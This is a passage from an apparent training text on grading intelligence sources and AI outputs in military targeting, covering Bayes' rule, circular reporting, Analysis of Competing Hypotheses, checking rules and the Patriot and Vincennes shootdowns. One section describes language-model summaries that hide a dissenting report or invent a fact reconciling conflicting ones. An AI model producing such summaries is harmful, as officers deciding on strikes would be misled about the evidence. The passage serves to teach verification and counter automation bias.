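In the United States, two Intelligence Community Directives require analysts to explain their sources and their uncertainty in words. Directive 203 was first issued in 2007, after inquiries into the 11 September 2001 attacks and the false assessment of Iraq's weapons. Its 2015 version contains nine standards for sound analysis. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods, express and explain uncertainty, and separate the underlying intelligence from their assumptions and judgements.

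Directive 203 also ties words to numbers, which the Admiralty code does not. "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" 80 to 95 and "almost certain" 95 to 99. On that scale, the captains' readings of "fairly reliable" would range from "unlikely" to "likely".

Official guidance also tells analysts to assess probability and confidence independently, which causes much the same problem as assigning letter and number grades independently. An analyst who puts an event at 99 per cent is already almost certain, so it makes little sense to add that confidence is low.

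Reviewers check finished products against these standards. *The ODNI rating scale issues abound* (van Gelder, 2019) describes the procedure, in which two raters agree on a score and comment on each standard, and a third checks their work. But controlled experiments have found limits to how consistently raters can apply the criteria.

Directive 206 covers sourcing. Pangea Research's *Show Your Work* explains that readers must be able to judge the quality and scope of the sources behind an analysis and retrieve the originals. Babel Street's *Reliable and verifiable OSINT with new standard* describes a newer rule for open sources, such as websites and social media posts. Under this rule, each citation must include a source descriptor, a brief account of what affects the source's quality or credibility.

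These rules suggest how to cite an AI summary. If a language model condenses five reports into a paragraph and the analyst cites only the model, readers cannot retrieve the reports. The analyst should cite all five and name the model and its version as part of the method. But both directives govern analytic products, and a yellow box on a targeting map may well not count as one.

### Grading an AI output

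The simplest option is to give the AI system a letter grade based on its test record, much as a source is graded on its past use. An engineer could set the grade before a shift, which would take none of the officer's time. But *A Semantic-Based Model to Assess Information for Intelligence* finds that letter grades reflect a source's past use and ignore the conditions of its present use. Maven's older accuracy figures, which more than halved in bad weather, might justify a C on an ordinary day but only a D in snow.

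Samet's idea of separate records for different kinds of information would help here. A system could have a B for vehicles in clear weather, a D for vehicles in snow, and an F for anything that nobody has tested. After a major update, the system would return to F until someone retests it.

Finer categories need more testing, however. If a system is right in 18 of 20 tests, its measured accuracy is 90 per cent, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 97 per cent. With 180 right out of 200, the range narrows to about 85 to 93 per cent. A unit that splits 200 tests evenly among ten conditions has only 20 for each.

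The second option is to grade each output for credibility, as an analyst would grade any report. This takes account of the case at hand, but it is slow. At ten minutes each, 400 outputs a day would take about 67 hours of staff time. Analysts may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose the software labels the community centre a weapons store partly because of the informant's report, and an analyst finds that report in the files and gives the output a 1. That grade is wrong, because a 1 requires evidence that the system did not use. The system's own confidence score doesn't qualify either, because it comes from the same calculation as the label.

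Software could also give the output the lowest grade among its inputs. This is quick and looks cautious, but it can make the grade too high or too low. Suppose the label depends on a B2 image and a B3 report both being right. By the captains' averages, their chances of being right are 81 and 67 per cent. If the two are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.81 × 0.67, or about 54 per cent, which is lower than either. But if the system adds an E4 rumour that the conclusion does not need, the output falls to E4, although the stronger evidence is unchanged.

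The rule is even harder to apply to mixed grades, because it is not obvious whether A5 or E1 is lower. Taking the worst letter and the worst number separately turns that pair into E5, which the captains put at 14 per cent, far below either input. No way of combining input grades can reveal an error the model made in drawing its conclusion.

A workable scheme would combine parts of each option. An engineer would set the letter for the type of claim and the conditions, an analyst would set the number using evidence from outside the system, and the display would show the weakest input essential to the conclusion. Each claim needs its own grade because an AI label can combine fact and interpretation in a couple of words, and Icard notes that officers using the present procedure fail to distinguish the two.

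For the community centre, "lorries stood outside on four nights" might get a B1 if the vision model has a good record with lorries in similar images and a patrol saw them independently. "Weapons store" would get an F3, because nobody has tested the system on identifying what buildings are used for and no outside evidence confirms the claim. The weakest input that the "weapons store" claim depends on is the informant's B3 report. The aid agency's F4 report should appear beside these grades, because readers couldn't tell from the grades alone that it exists.

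Grades also need to change when new information emerges about a source. If the informant turns out to have invented his story, every output that relied on him needs a new grade, but an officer may never learn which outputs are affected unless the software records which reports each one used. Officers may also be slow to adjust. In two studies of responses to new information about a source's reliability, analysts were less likely to change their judgement significantly when they had a lot of material to analyse.

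## Weighing sources that disagree with each other and with the AI

A grade such as B3 or F4 shows an officer how far to trust one report, but not what to believe when several reports conflict or an informant contradicts the AI. Probability theory offers a method for deciding what to believe in those cases, and trainees can learn it from a single case.

### One building and three reports

An officer has to judge whether a building is an enemy command post. About 20 per cent of similar buildings in the area are command posts. An AI system flags this one as a command post, an informant says it is a clinic, and an intercepted call seems to support the AI.

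The calculation is easier with odds than with percentages. A chance of 20 per cent equals odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, because there are four other buildings for every command post. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the building is a command post than if it is not. Dividing the odds by the odds plus one turns them back into a chance. Statisticians call this method Bayes' rule.

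The AI flags 90 per cent of real command posts (its hit rate) and 10 per cent of other buildings (its false alarm rate), so the likelihood ratio of a flag is 90 / 10, or 9. A flag raises the odds that a building is a command post from 0.25 to 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, which is a chance of 2.25 / 3.25, or 69 per cent. Trainees who expect 90 per cent can check this by counting. Of 1,000 such buildings, 200 are command posts and the AI flags 180 of them. It also flags 80 of the other 800, so 180 of its 260 flags, or 69 per cent, are right.

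As far as his handler can tell, the informant is right three times in four. He would call 25 per cent of command posts and 75 per cent of other buildings clinics, a ratio of one third. His report of a clinic therefore lowers the odds that the building is a command post to 0.75, a 43 per cent chance. In the count, he would call 45 of the 180 flagged command posts and 60 of the 80 other flagged buildings clinics, so 45 of the 105 buildings he calls clinics are command posts, which is again 43 per cent.

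An engineer finds that the AI had already used the intercept when it flagged the building. The AI's ratio of 9 therefore includes the intercept's weight, and the chance stays at 43 per cent. Counting the intercept again, with its ratio of 4, would wrongly raise the odds to 3 and the chance to 75 per cent.

| Step | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Chance of a command post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | none | 0.25 | 20% |
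| The AI flags the building | 9 | 2.25 | 69% |
| The informant says "clinic" | 1/3 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Error: counting the intercept again | 4 | 3 | 75% |

The 43 per cent is right if the flag already reflects everything the intercept can tell the officer. It is too high if the intercept was the AI's only evidence, because a flag based only on the intercept cannot be stronger evidence than the intercept itself. In that case the officer should replace the 9 with a 4, which lowers the chance to 25 per cent. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) makes the general point that when a person's information overlaps with the AI's, the AI's probability alone may not be enough for a good decision. The officer also needs to know what evidence the AI based it on.

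An officer can make a similar error with the starting figure. If the AI displays "69 per cent" and its developers have already allowed for how rare command posts are, the officer should start from 69 per cent, because applying the 20 per cent again would count the rarity twice.

### How much the guesses matter

Tests on similar buildings, if anyone has run them, can supply the AI's hit and false alarm rates. The informant's ratio is closer to a guess. He may also be telling the truth about a clinic on the ground floor while a command post operates in the basement. If buildings often house both, his report is weaker evidence against a command post, and its ratio should be nearer to 1.

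The table shows the final chance for different guesses, with the hit rate fixed at 90 per cent and the starting chance at 20 per cent:

| AI's false alarm rate | Weak informant (ratio 2/3) | Informant as above (1/3) | Very good informant (1/10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 60% | 31% |
| 10% | 60% | 43% | 18% |
| 20% | 43% | 27% | 10% |
| 30% | 33% | 20% | 7% |

The starting chance matters just as much. With the original ratios, a starting chance of 5 per cent rises to 14 per cent, and one of 50 per cent rises to 75 per cent.

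An officer who reports only "43 per cent" is therefore claiming more precision than the evidence allows. If the false alarm rate could be anywhere from 5 to 20 per cent, an honest answer is "somewhere between 27 and 60 per cent, mainly because we don't know how often the AI is wrong about clinics". With that answer, the staff also know what to find out next.

The numbers in such sums are guesses, and critics can fairly object that they look scientific. An officer who weighs the reports by instinct is also guessing, but in a way that colleagues cannot see. Two officers who write down their ratios may find that they agree about the informant and disagree only about the AI, so they know what they need to settle.

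### Circular reporting and Curveball

The repeated intercept is a simple case of circular reporting, in which one original report reaches the reader by several routes and looks like independent confirmation. Suppose a rumour with a ratio of 3 reaches the officer through an informant, an allied service, a news site and a database entry. Counting it once raises a 20 per cent chance to 43 per cent, but counting it four times multiplies the odds by 81 and raises the chance to 95 per cent, even if everyone passed it on in good faith.

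The standard historical warning is Curveball, the code name of an Iraqi who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that he had worked on mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The Germans passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent out almost 100 reports based on it. American officers could not question him until 2004. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that several sources had described such laboratories. Another of these sources was a defector whom the DIA had already identified as a fabricator. A presidential commission found in 2005 that virtually all the intelligence on the mobile laboratories had come from Curveball, and in 2011 he admitted that he had made the story up.

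Most of those reports relayed parts of one man's account, so the case is not a perfect example of circular reporting. The same lesson applies, because a hundred reports from one witness still come from a single source. Their agreement shows only that his account was consistent, and a false account can be consistent too.

Data fusion, in which software merges information from many sources into one picture, makes the repetition harder to see. An analyst who reads four reports in full may notice the same odd phrase or wrong street number in each. Software that reduces the reports to four entries about one building can remove the phrase that linked them. If the software then produces a summary and another program treats it as a new document, the rumour appears to have a fifth source. Copying between databases can also give each version a new date and a different owner.

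Two AI models can make the same errors too. If both were trained on similar images and are given the same satellite image, a decoy that fools one will probably fool the other, so the second model's agreement should add very little to an operator's confidence.

Trainees can practise drawing a family tree of the evidence, tracing each item back to the person or sensor that made the original observation, and then counting only those observations. Identical mistakes are the best clue to copying, since independent witnesses rarely get the same detail wrong in the same way. If an item can be traced only to "allied reporting" or "multiple sources", the cautious assumption is that it adds nothing until somebody finds its origin.

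### When a language model summarises the disagreement

Officers increasingly read a model's summary instead of the reports themselves. Suppose two reports identify a building as a command post and a third identifies it as a clinic. A good summary shows the conflict and attributes each claim to its source. A worse one states that the building is a command post and omits the clinic report. The most misleading summary contains an invented fact that reconciles the reports, such as "the building, formerly a clinic, is now a command post". That sentence reads well and accounts for every report, but none of them mentioned a change of use.

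Gustafson, who teaches intelligence studies at Brunel University, argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that AI systems struggle with the fragmentary, contradictory and deliberately manipulated information that intelligence staff work with, and that analysts may not notice when a system invents something. This is a judgement, and Gustafson gives no test results to support it. Such judgements also go out of date quickly, and a unit cannot learn from them how its own model behaves.

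A unit can test how a model handles contradictions by giving it sets of documents with known contradictions and counting how many summaries show, hide or wrongly settle each one. The sets should vary in ways that might sway the model, such as putting the dissenting report last or including three copies of one side's report. Twenty sets are too few, because a model that shows the disagreement in all of them could still have a true failure rate as high as 14 per cent.

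On shift, an officer can ask the model for a table that lists each claim with its original source and any report that contradicts it. A missing report is easier to spot in a table than in a paragraph. The model can still make mistakes in the table, so the officer should open the original reports on both sides of any conflict that affects the decision.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence services rarely teach their analysts to multiply odds. They are more likely to teach Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer of the CIA designed to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out the procedure in eight steps:

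1. Identify the possible hypotheses, preferably in a group of people with different perspectives.
2. List the important evidence and arguments for and against each one.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and judge which items best tell the hypotheses apart.
4. Reconsider the hypotheses and delete the evidence that does not help to choose between them.
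5. Draw tentative conclusions by trying to disprove each hypothesis.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the rejected ones.
8. List future events that would show that the conclusion needs to change.

The controversial part of ACH is its scoring. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, explain that analysts rate each item from −2 (highly inconsistent with the hypothesis) to 2 (highly consistent), but add up only the negative ratings. In their example, hypothesis A has four ratings of 2 and one of −2, while hypothesis B has three zeros, a 1 and a −1. A totals −2 and B totals −1, so ACH ranks B as more likely, although almost nothing supports it. Mandel and his colleagues suspect that the rule misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that evidence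 can refute a general theory but never prove it. A single inconsistent report seldom refutes a specific claim such as "this building is a command post" in the way that one black swan refutes "all swans are white".

ACH also does not account for the starting chance. In the command post case, an analyst might rate the AI's flag −2 against "clinic" and the informant's report −1 against "command post", so ACH would favour the command post. That is reasonable on the evidence alone, since 9 × 1/3 gives odds of 3 to 1 for the command post. But command posts are so rare that the building is still more likely than not to be something else.

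### Trials of ACH

The most informative trial involved 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. The researchers randomly assigned 25 analysts to half a day of training in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and told them to use the method. The other 25 worked as they liked. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports how the analysts worked, and the 2018 paper analyses the probabilities they gave in the same experiment.

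All of them had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population. They also had 12 clues, such as the languages he spoke, and knew what percentage of each tribe each clue fitted. The right answer was the Conda, with a 46 per cent chance. Exact arithmetic on the clues alone would wrongly put the Acanda narrowly first, at about 36 per cent to the Conda's 33. The Acanda made up only 5 per cent of the population, so their true chance was 8 per cent.

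| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered which clues were most informative | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was to their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own workings | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

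The training changed how people worked but not how often they were right. Only five of the 25 analysts trained in ACH followed its rule of counting just the inconsistent evidence. Nineteen counted both consistent and inconsistent evidence, as did most of the untrained group. Mandel and colleagues found that the ACH group was better at judging which clues were useful, but the untrained group's probabilities were a little more accurate and coherent.

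The trial was too small to show that ACH has no effect on accuracy. With about 25 people in each group, a difference of 36 to 33 per cent is compatible with effects ranging from a loss of roughly 24 percentage points to a gain of 29. The task also listed all four hypotheses, so it could not test whether ACH helps analysts think of possibilities they would otherwise miss. Dhami and colleagues reply that real problems are messier, and that a method which does not help with a tidy problem is unlikely to do better with a messy one. That is plausible for ACH's scoring rule, but less so for its first step, listing the hypotheses, which the task had already done.

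Other trials had similar results. Lehner and colleagues tested 24 people in 2008 and found that ACH reduced confirmation bias only in those without analytic experience, partly because the experienced people showed less bias to begin with. Martha Whitesmith, a critic whom Gustafson cites, tested the version taught by Britain's Cabinet Office, using a scenario adapted from the Iraq weapons case. ACH had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias or on how much the order of the evidence influenced participants. The possibility that a source was lying had the most effect on their judgements of credibility.

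Earlier evidence was more favourable to ACH. Robert Folker of the US Air Force compared it with less formal approaches in a January 2000 paper and found that it had a significant advantage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006). A 2009 US government handbook calls ACH "highly effective" for large amounts of data, but Mandel and colleagues point out that the handbook cites no evidence.

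Gustafson's more interesting defence of structured techniques is that they make an analyst's reasoning visible, whether or not they improve accuracy. He holds that critics misunderstand the purpose of these "thinking tools", which let a commander see the assumptions and let reviewers learn from the mistakes later. The British trial gives this argument some support, because all 25 ACH analysts left workings that the researchers could compare with their conclusions, while nine of the 25 untrained analysts did not. But nine of the ACH analysts reached a conclusion that their own matrix did not support, so a commander who saw only the matrix would have been misled about how they reached it.

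Gustafson also argues that structure lowers the risk of catastrophic misjudgement, and suggests that it may explain why American and British analysts foresaw Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 when others did not. But the American and British services also differed from the others in their sources and habits, so the example cannot establish that structure was the reason.

Operators would do well to keep the matrix, the search for alternatives and the sensitivity check, but drop the rule that ignores supporting evidence. Britain's Defence Intelligence has already moved some way towards this. Its handbook tells analysts to ask how likely each piece of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and to add up the scores for each hypothesis. The answer to that question is half of a likelihood ratio, but the totals still leave out how likely each hypothesis was before the evidence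 was considered.

### Teaching Bayes' rule with counts

The count of 1,000 buildings uses natural frequencies, which present a problem as numbers of cases instead of percentages. Researchers have studied the technique most in medicine. In a well-known problem, 1 per cent of women screened have breast cancer, and the test detects 80 per cent of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6 per cent of healthy women. In one study, 95 out of 100 physicians put the chance that a woman with a positive result had cancer about ten times too high. Counting cases makes the answer easier to see. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Another 95 women test positive but are healthy, so the chance is 8 in 103, or just under 8 per cent.

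*Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015) describes teaching this method to 43 trainees at a Canadian military intelligence school. The trainees first solved eight problems in about 15 minutes. In each, they gave the chance that a mystery person belonged to group A and the chance that the person belonged to group B, then chose a group. An instructor then showed them how to draw a tree of counts and pick out the relevant branches. Most classes used the example of detecting an insurgent. Immediately afterwards, the trainees solved eight matching problems.

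Before the lesson, 54 per cent of the trainees consistently gave two chances that added up to 100 per cent. Afterwards 83 per cent did. These figures leave out three trainees who had answered "fifty-fifty" to most of the first set. The share who always chose the group they had rated as more likely rose from 53 to 83 per cent. The trainees' answers also moved closer to those Bayes' rule gives, improving most where the errors had been largest.

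The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the first eight problems. Mandel did not retest the trainees later, but cites three experiments by other researchers in which people who learned with such counts kept their gains for five weeks to three months. People who learned the formula instead lost much of theirs.

Two other limits matter more for work with AI recommendations. In every test problem the two groups were equally common, so the results cannot show whether the trainees learned to allow for a rare target. Each problem also supplied one clue with exact percentages, so the trainees did not have to estimate a ratio or notice that two reports had the same origin. A course for operators could keep the trees and add problems in which command posts are rare, the false alarm rate is uncertain and one report is a copy of another.

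Mandel and colleagues also improved the probabilities from the British trial without any training. They adjusted each analyst's four answers to add up to 100 per cent, then averaged the answers of several analysts. The average error fell by 61 per cent. A staff with time to spare could do this with a spreadsheet, provided that the analysts make their estimates separately. If they all start from the same AI summary, averaging will not remove an error in it.

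### Weighing the AI against one's own judgement

Knowing the rule doesn't help much if people misjudge how good their own evidence is. In a paper revised in January 2026, Agarwal and colleagues, economists at MIT and Purdue University, studied this through an online experiment with American adults. In the first stage, 1,501 participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they saw a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had calibrated. They could also search the web, and earned more for accurate answers.

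The participants were right 73.5 per cent of the time, almost the same as if they had always followed the AI (73.3 per cent), because their own judgement helped in some cases and hurt in others. When the AI gave a probability of 50 per cent, which gave them no guidance, they were right 62 per cent of the time, which shows that they had something to add. When it gave a probability below 33 or above 69 per cent, they would have done better to follow it.

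Participants usually went wrong because they trusted themselves too much, not because they distrusted the AI. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29 per cent were true. The researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight people gave the AI would add only 0.1. An instructor who saw these participants overrule good advice might have taught them how accurate the AI was, when the main problem was their overconfidence.

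Professionals may weigh evidence differently from the participants in the fact-checking experiment. An earlier study that Agarwal worked on found that radiologists gave too little weight to the AI and were not overconfident in their own readings. On a scale where 1 is the correct weight, the radiologists gave the AI 0.26 and themselves 0.87, while the fact-checkers gave the AI 0.8 and themselves 1.6. As a rough illustration, an officer might treat the informant's report as his own evidence and weigh it against the AI's 69 per cent. The right answer is 43 per cent, but he would arrive at about 25 per cent with the fact-checkers' weights and about 32 per cent with the radiologists'. He would underrate the chance of a command post in both cases, but would need different training in each.

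The experiment does not show which of these groups military analysts resemble. Its conditions were also unusually favourable, because the AI was well calibrated and participants knew it. An officer who doubts a system in a city where it has not been tested may be right to give it less weight than its score suggests. These conditions also limit the finding that decisions were most accurate when the AI handled the cases in which it was confident and people handled the rest, as do the low stakes, since a mistake cost a participant only a small bonus.

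The participants also put in less effort when the AI's rating was more certain, spending about 40 per cent less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50 per cent. This did little harm overall, but when the AI put the chance of truth below 25 per cent, the participants' own information became slightly less accurate. An officer who puts less effort into checking a high-confidence flag on a command post may never reach the informant's report about the clinic.

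## Deciding when to question a recommendation

No staff can verify everything, so officers need a rule for choosing what to check. It makes sense to put less effort into high-confidence flags if those flags are rarely wrong and a mistake would do little harm, but doing so is reckless if either condition fails.

### The checking rule

A check is worth making when p × d × L is greater than c, where:

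- p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong
- d is the chance that the check would reveal the error in time to change the decision
- L is the loss that catching the error would avoid
- c is the cost of the check, including any harm from the delay

L and c must be on the same scale, so suppose a unit scores both in points. It sets L, the harm from hitting the wrong warehouse, at 1,000 and c, the burden of a check, at 5. The check catches 70 per cent of errors. If 2 per cent of such recommendations are wrong, the check is worth 0.02 × 0.7 × 1,000 = 14 points, and the officer should make it. If only 0.2 per cent are wrong, it is worth 1.4 points, and the officer should skip it. The break-even error rate is 5 / (0.7 × 1,000), or about 0.7 per cent.

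Few units could tell from experience whether the error rate of their recommendations is above or below that threshold. If an officer has checked 50 recommendations and found no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 6 per cent. To be reasonably sure that it is below 0.7 per cent, the unit would need to check about 420 random recommendations in a row without finding an error.

When officers don't have time for every worthwhile check, they should start with those that gain the most points per minute. A check worth 14 points that takes 20 minutes gains 0.7 points a minute, while one worth 6 points that takes 5 minutes gains 1.2, so the second check should come first.

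### Five triggers

Nobody will do this arithmetic for every yellow box on a busy shift. Instructors can instead teach five triggers, each a sign that p, d or L is higher than usual:

| Trigger | Effect on the rule | A good first check |
|---|---|---|
| Old inputs | Raises p, because the site may have changed | Compare the newest image with older ones |
| A single source | Raises p, because no independent report could have exposed a mistake | Find out who made the original observation |
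| Contradiction | Raises p, and often d, because the conflict shows where to look | Open the original reports on both sides |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Raises p, because the system's past accuracy may not apply | Ask an engineer whether anyone has tested the system in these conditions |
| Irreversible harm | Raises L | Get confirmation from outside the system before acting |

In the warehouse example, a trigger that makes an error about four times as likely is enough to make a recommendation with a 0.2 per cent chance of error worth checking. A contradiction can raise the chance of error by far more percentage points. In the earlier command post example, the informant's report raised the chance that the AI's flag was wrong from 31 to 57 per cent.

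The last trigger applies to every strike that could kill someone, so it sets a minimum check for all of them. The other four triggers show which strikes need further checks. Officers should also check a few recommendations at random when no trigger applies, because otherwise they will not learn how often the system is wrong in cases that look routine.

### What the rule leaves out

The law requires some checks regardless of the arithmetic. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its law of war manual also requires feasible precautions. An officer therefore cannot skip a feasible check of a target just because the system is usually right. The rule can only help the officer decide which checks to do first and what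 to check beyond the legal minimum.

A check can also lead an officer to reject good advice. Suppose this happens with 1 per cent of correct recommendations and loses 500 points each time. The expected loss is 0.98 × 0.01 × 500, or 4.9 points, which reduces the value of the check in the first example from 14 points to 9.1. At 2 per cent, its value falls to 4.2 points, which is less than the 5 points deducted for making the check, so the officer would do better not to check.

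The rule also treats the harm from delay as fixed, although commanders partly control it. If they demand hundreds of targets a day from a small staff, every check delays something else, and the rule will seem to justify skipping most checks. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) argues that if operators of Israel's Lavender system had no reasonable chance to verify targets, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. More operator training would not fix wrongful use of this kind.

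The unit bears the burden of checking, while the people in the building bear most of the loss if nobody checks. An officer under pressure may therefore underestimate L, so it is better for a commander to set the values before the shift begins.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot tracks objects by radar, and its software classifies them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a person authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it.

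The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They queried it with an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) system and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

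The symbol was wrong because the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending to land fit them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about. The Patriot crew lacked most of the information that could have exposed the mistake. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second IFF mode, which all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture and had to contact headquarters through a neighbouring battery.

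The crew could still have waited. The British inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting was a very risky way to check the classification, because if the missile had been real, the delay might have killed them.

The crews also had little idea how likely a false alarm was. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in 30 days, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, while Patriot engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have shown about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that two of the 11 engagements by US batteries (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft. The other nine were against ballistic missiles, so the only target that US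 crews shot down as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado, a friendly aircraft. One case cannot establish an error rate, but Patriot's good record against ballistic missiles was a poor guide to its other classifications.

Hawley, an Army psychologist who led a review of the shootdowns, found that tests had already shown that the software tended to misclassify aircraft. The crews' training never covered this problem. It consisted largely of rote drills and taught them to trust the system without question. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened the officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

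The second shootdown happened despite a new safeguard. Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that after the loss of the Tornado, batteries kept their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. A battalion officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The officer had either forgotten or never known that his order would remove the last barrier to firing. Operators need to learn which action commits the weapon, because any check after that point may come too late.

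The Army later began teaching trainees how to query the system's classifications. But Hawley writes that by 2017 it had not lengthened the training much, and that crews still made similar errors in tests when events departed from the script.

### The USS Vincennes

The opposite failure occurred on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner accurately throughout. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares its recordings with the crew's accounts:

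| | What crew members reported or recalled | What the ship's system recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder signal | A military code that the crew linked to Iranian F-14 fighters | Only a code of the type that civilian aircraft use |
| Altitude at launch | About 7,000 to 10,000 feet, and falling | 12,950 feet, and climbing |
| Speed near launch | 445 knots | About 385 knots |

The confusion began with the transponder, the device on an aircraft that answers IFF queries. The operator who checked it left his equipment aimed at the airport for almost 90 seconds after the airliner had taken off. He probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, and he reported a possible F-14. Another crew member then began calling out that the aircraft was descending, although his own readout would have shown it climbing. The officer in charge of air defence did not look at the readout in front of him before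 passing this on to the captain. A Navy medical team suggested this was "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort the data to fit that expectation.

Some people judged the aircraft correctly. One officer on the Vincennes noticed that it was climbing and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge this but had nothing specific to check. If the officer had said "It's climbing, look at the altitude", the captain would have had the evidence and a way to confirm it. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had also decided that the aircraft was no threat, partly because of its course and the lack of fighter radar signals.

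The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered any warnings. Both concluded that the captain had acted reasonably given what he knew.

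Even on Crowe's view, somebody should have checked the altitude. Suppose there was only a 1 per cent chance that the aircraft was an airliner with 290 people aboard, and a 10 per cent chance that its true altitude would have changed the captain's mind. Checking would still have saved an expected 0.29 lives (0.01 × 0.1 × 290), and it would have taken a second or two.

### What the Army and Navy comparison suggests

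*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET study (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), compares how the Army used Patriot and the Navy used Aegis. The two systems have similar modes, from manual identification to automatic firing. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default. The Navy put more weight on human decisions. It had several qualified sailors work on identifying each track and warned them in its training material that IFF equipment could fail. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that doctrine, training and staffing can build automation bias into an organisation, but that favouring human judgement doesn't prevent disasters.

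The comparison is useful, but the official investigation contradicts Kahn and colleagues' claim that Aegis identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and military aircraft can also send civilian transponder codes. The crew overrode correct data about the airliner's altitude, but they never had a correct identification of it.

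The Navy training manual that the study quotes also dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it is not evidence of what the crew of the Vincennes had learned. Its advice is not always cautious, either. If time is short and an aircraft gives no correct IFF reply, the manual tells sailors to assume it is an enemy, much as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado.

On the Vincennes, three other crew members supported the claim that the aircraft was descending, but investigators could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion separately. If they had only heard it over the ship's internal network, their agreement was circular reporting and did not provide an independent check.

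Operators who notice a contradiction should check the doubtful claim, whether it comes from a machine or a person. The Patriot crews needed to know when the software misclassified aircraft, and the Vincennes crew needed to compare what a colleague was shouting with the number on the screen. Teaching operators to trust a system more, or less, would not have fixed both failures.

### The engine-fire study

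An aviation experiment shows how readily trained people follow wrong advice even when they can check it. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, had pilots in a simulator decide whether to shut down an engine. According to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary, 75 per cent of pilots shut down the engine that was not on fire when an automated checklist wrongly told them to, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the checklist. Only 25 per cent made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

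The lower figure shows that some pilots would have chosen the wrong engine even without the automated checklist. The exact figures may not apply to a targeting cell, where the contrary evidence is often in another database and not on the panel in front of the operator.

The percentages also don't show why the pilots went wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people do not look at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they see it and follow the system anyway. Officers with the weak form need a habit of looking, which the triggers can help build. Another reminder will achieve little for officers with the strong form, because they have already looked. They need to know when the system has been wrong before and have the authority to hold a recommendation based on other evidence.

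### Questions that get useful answers

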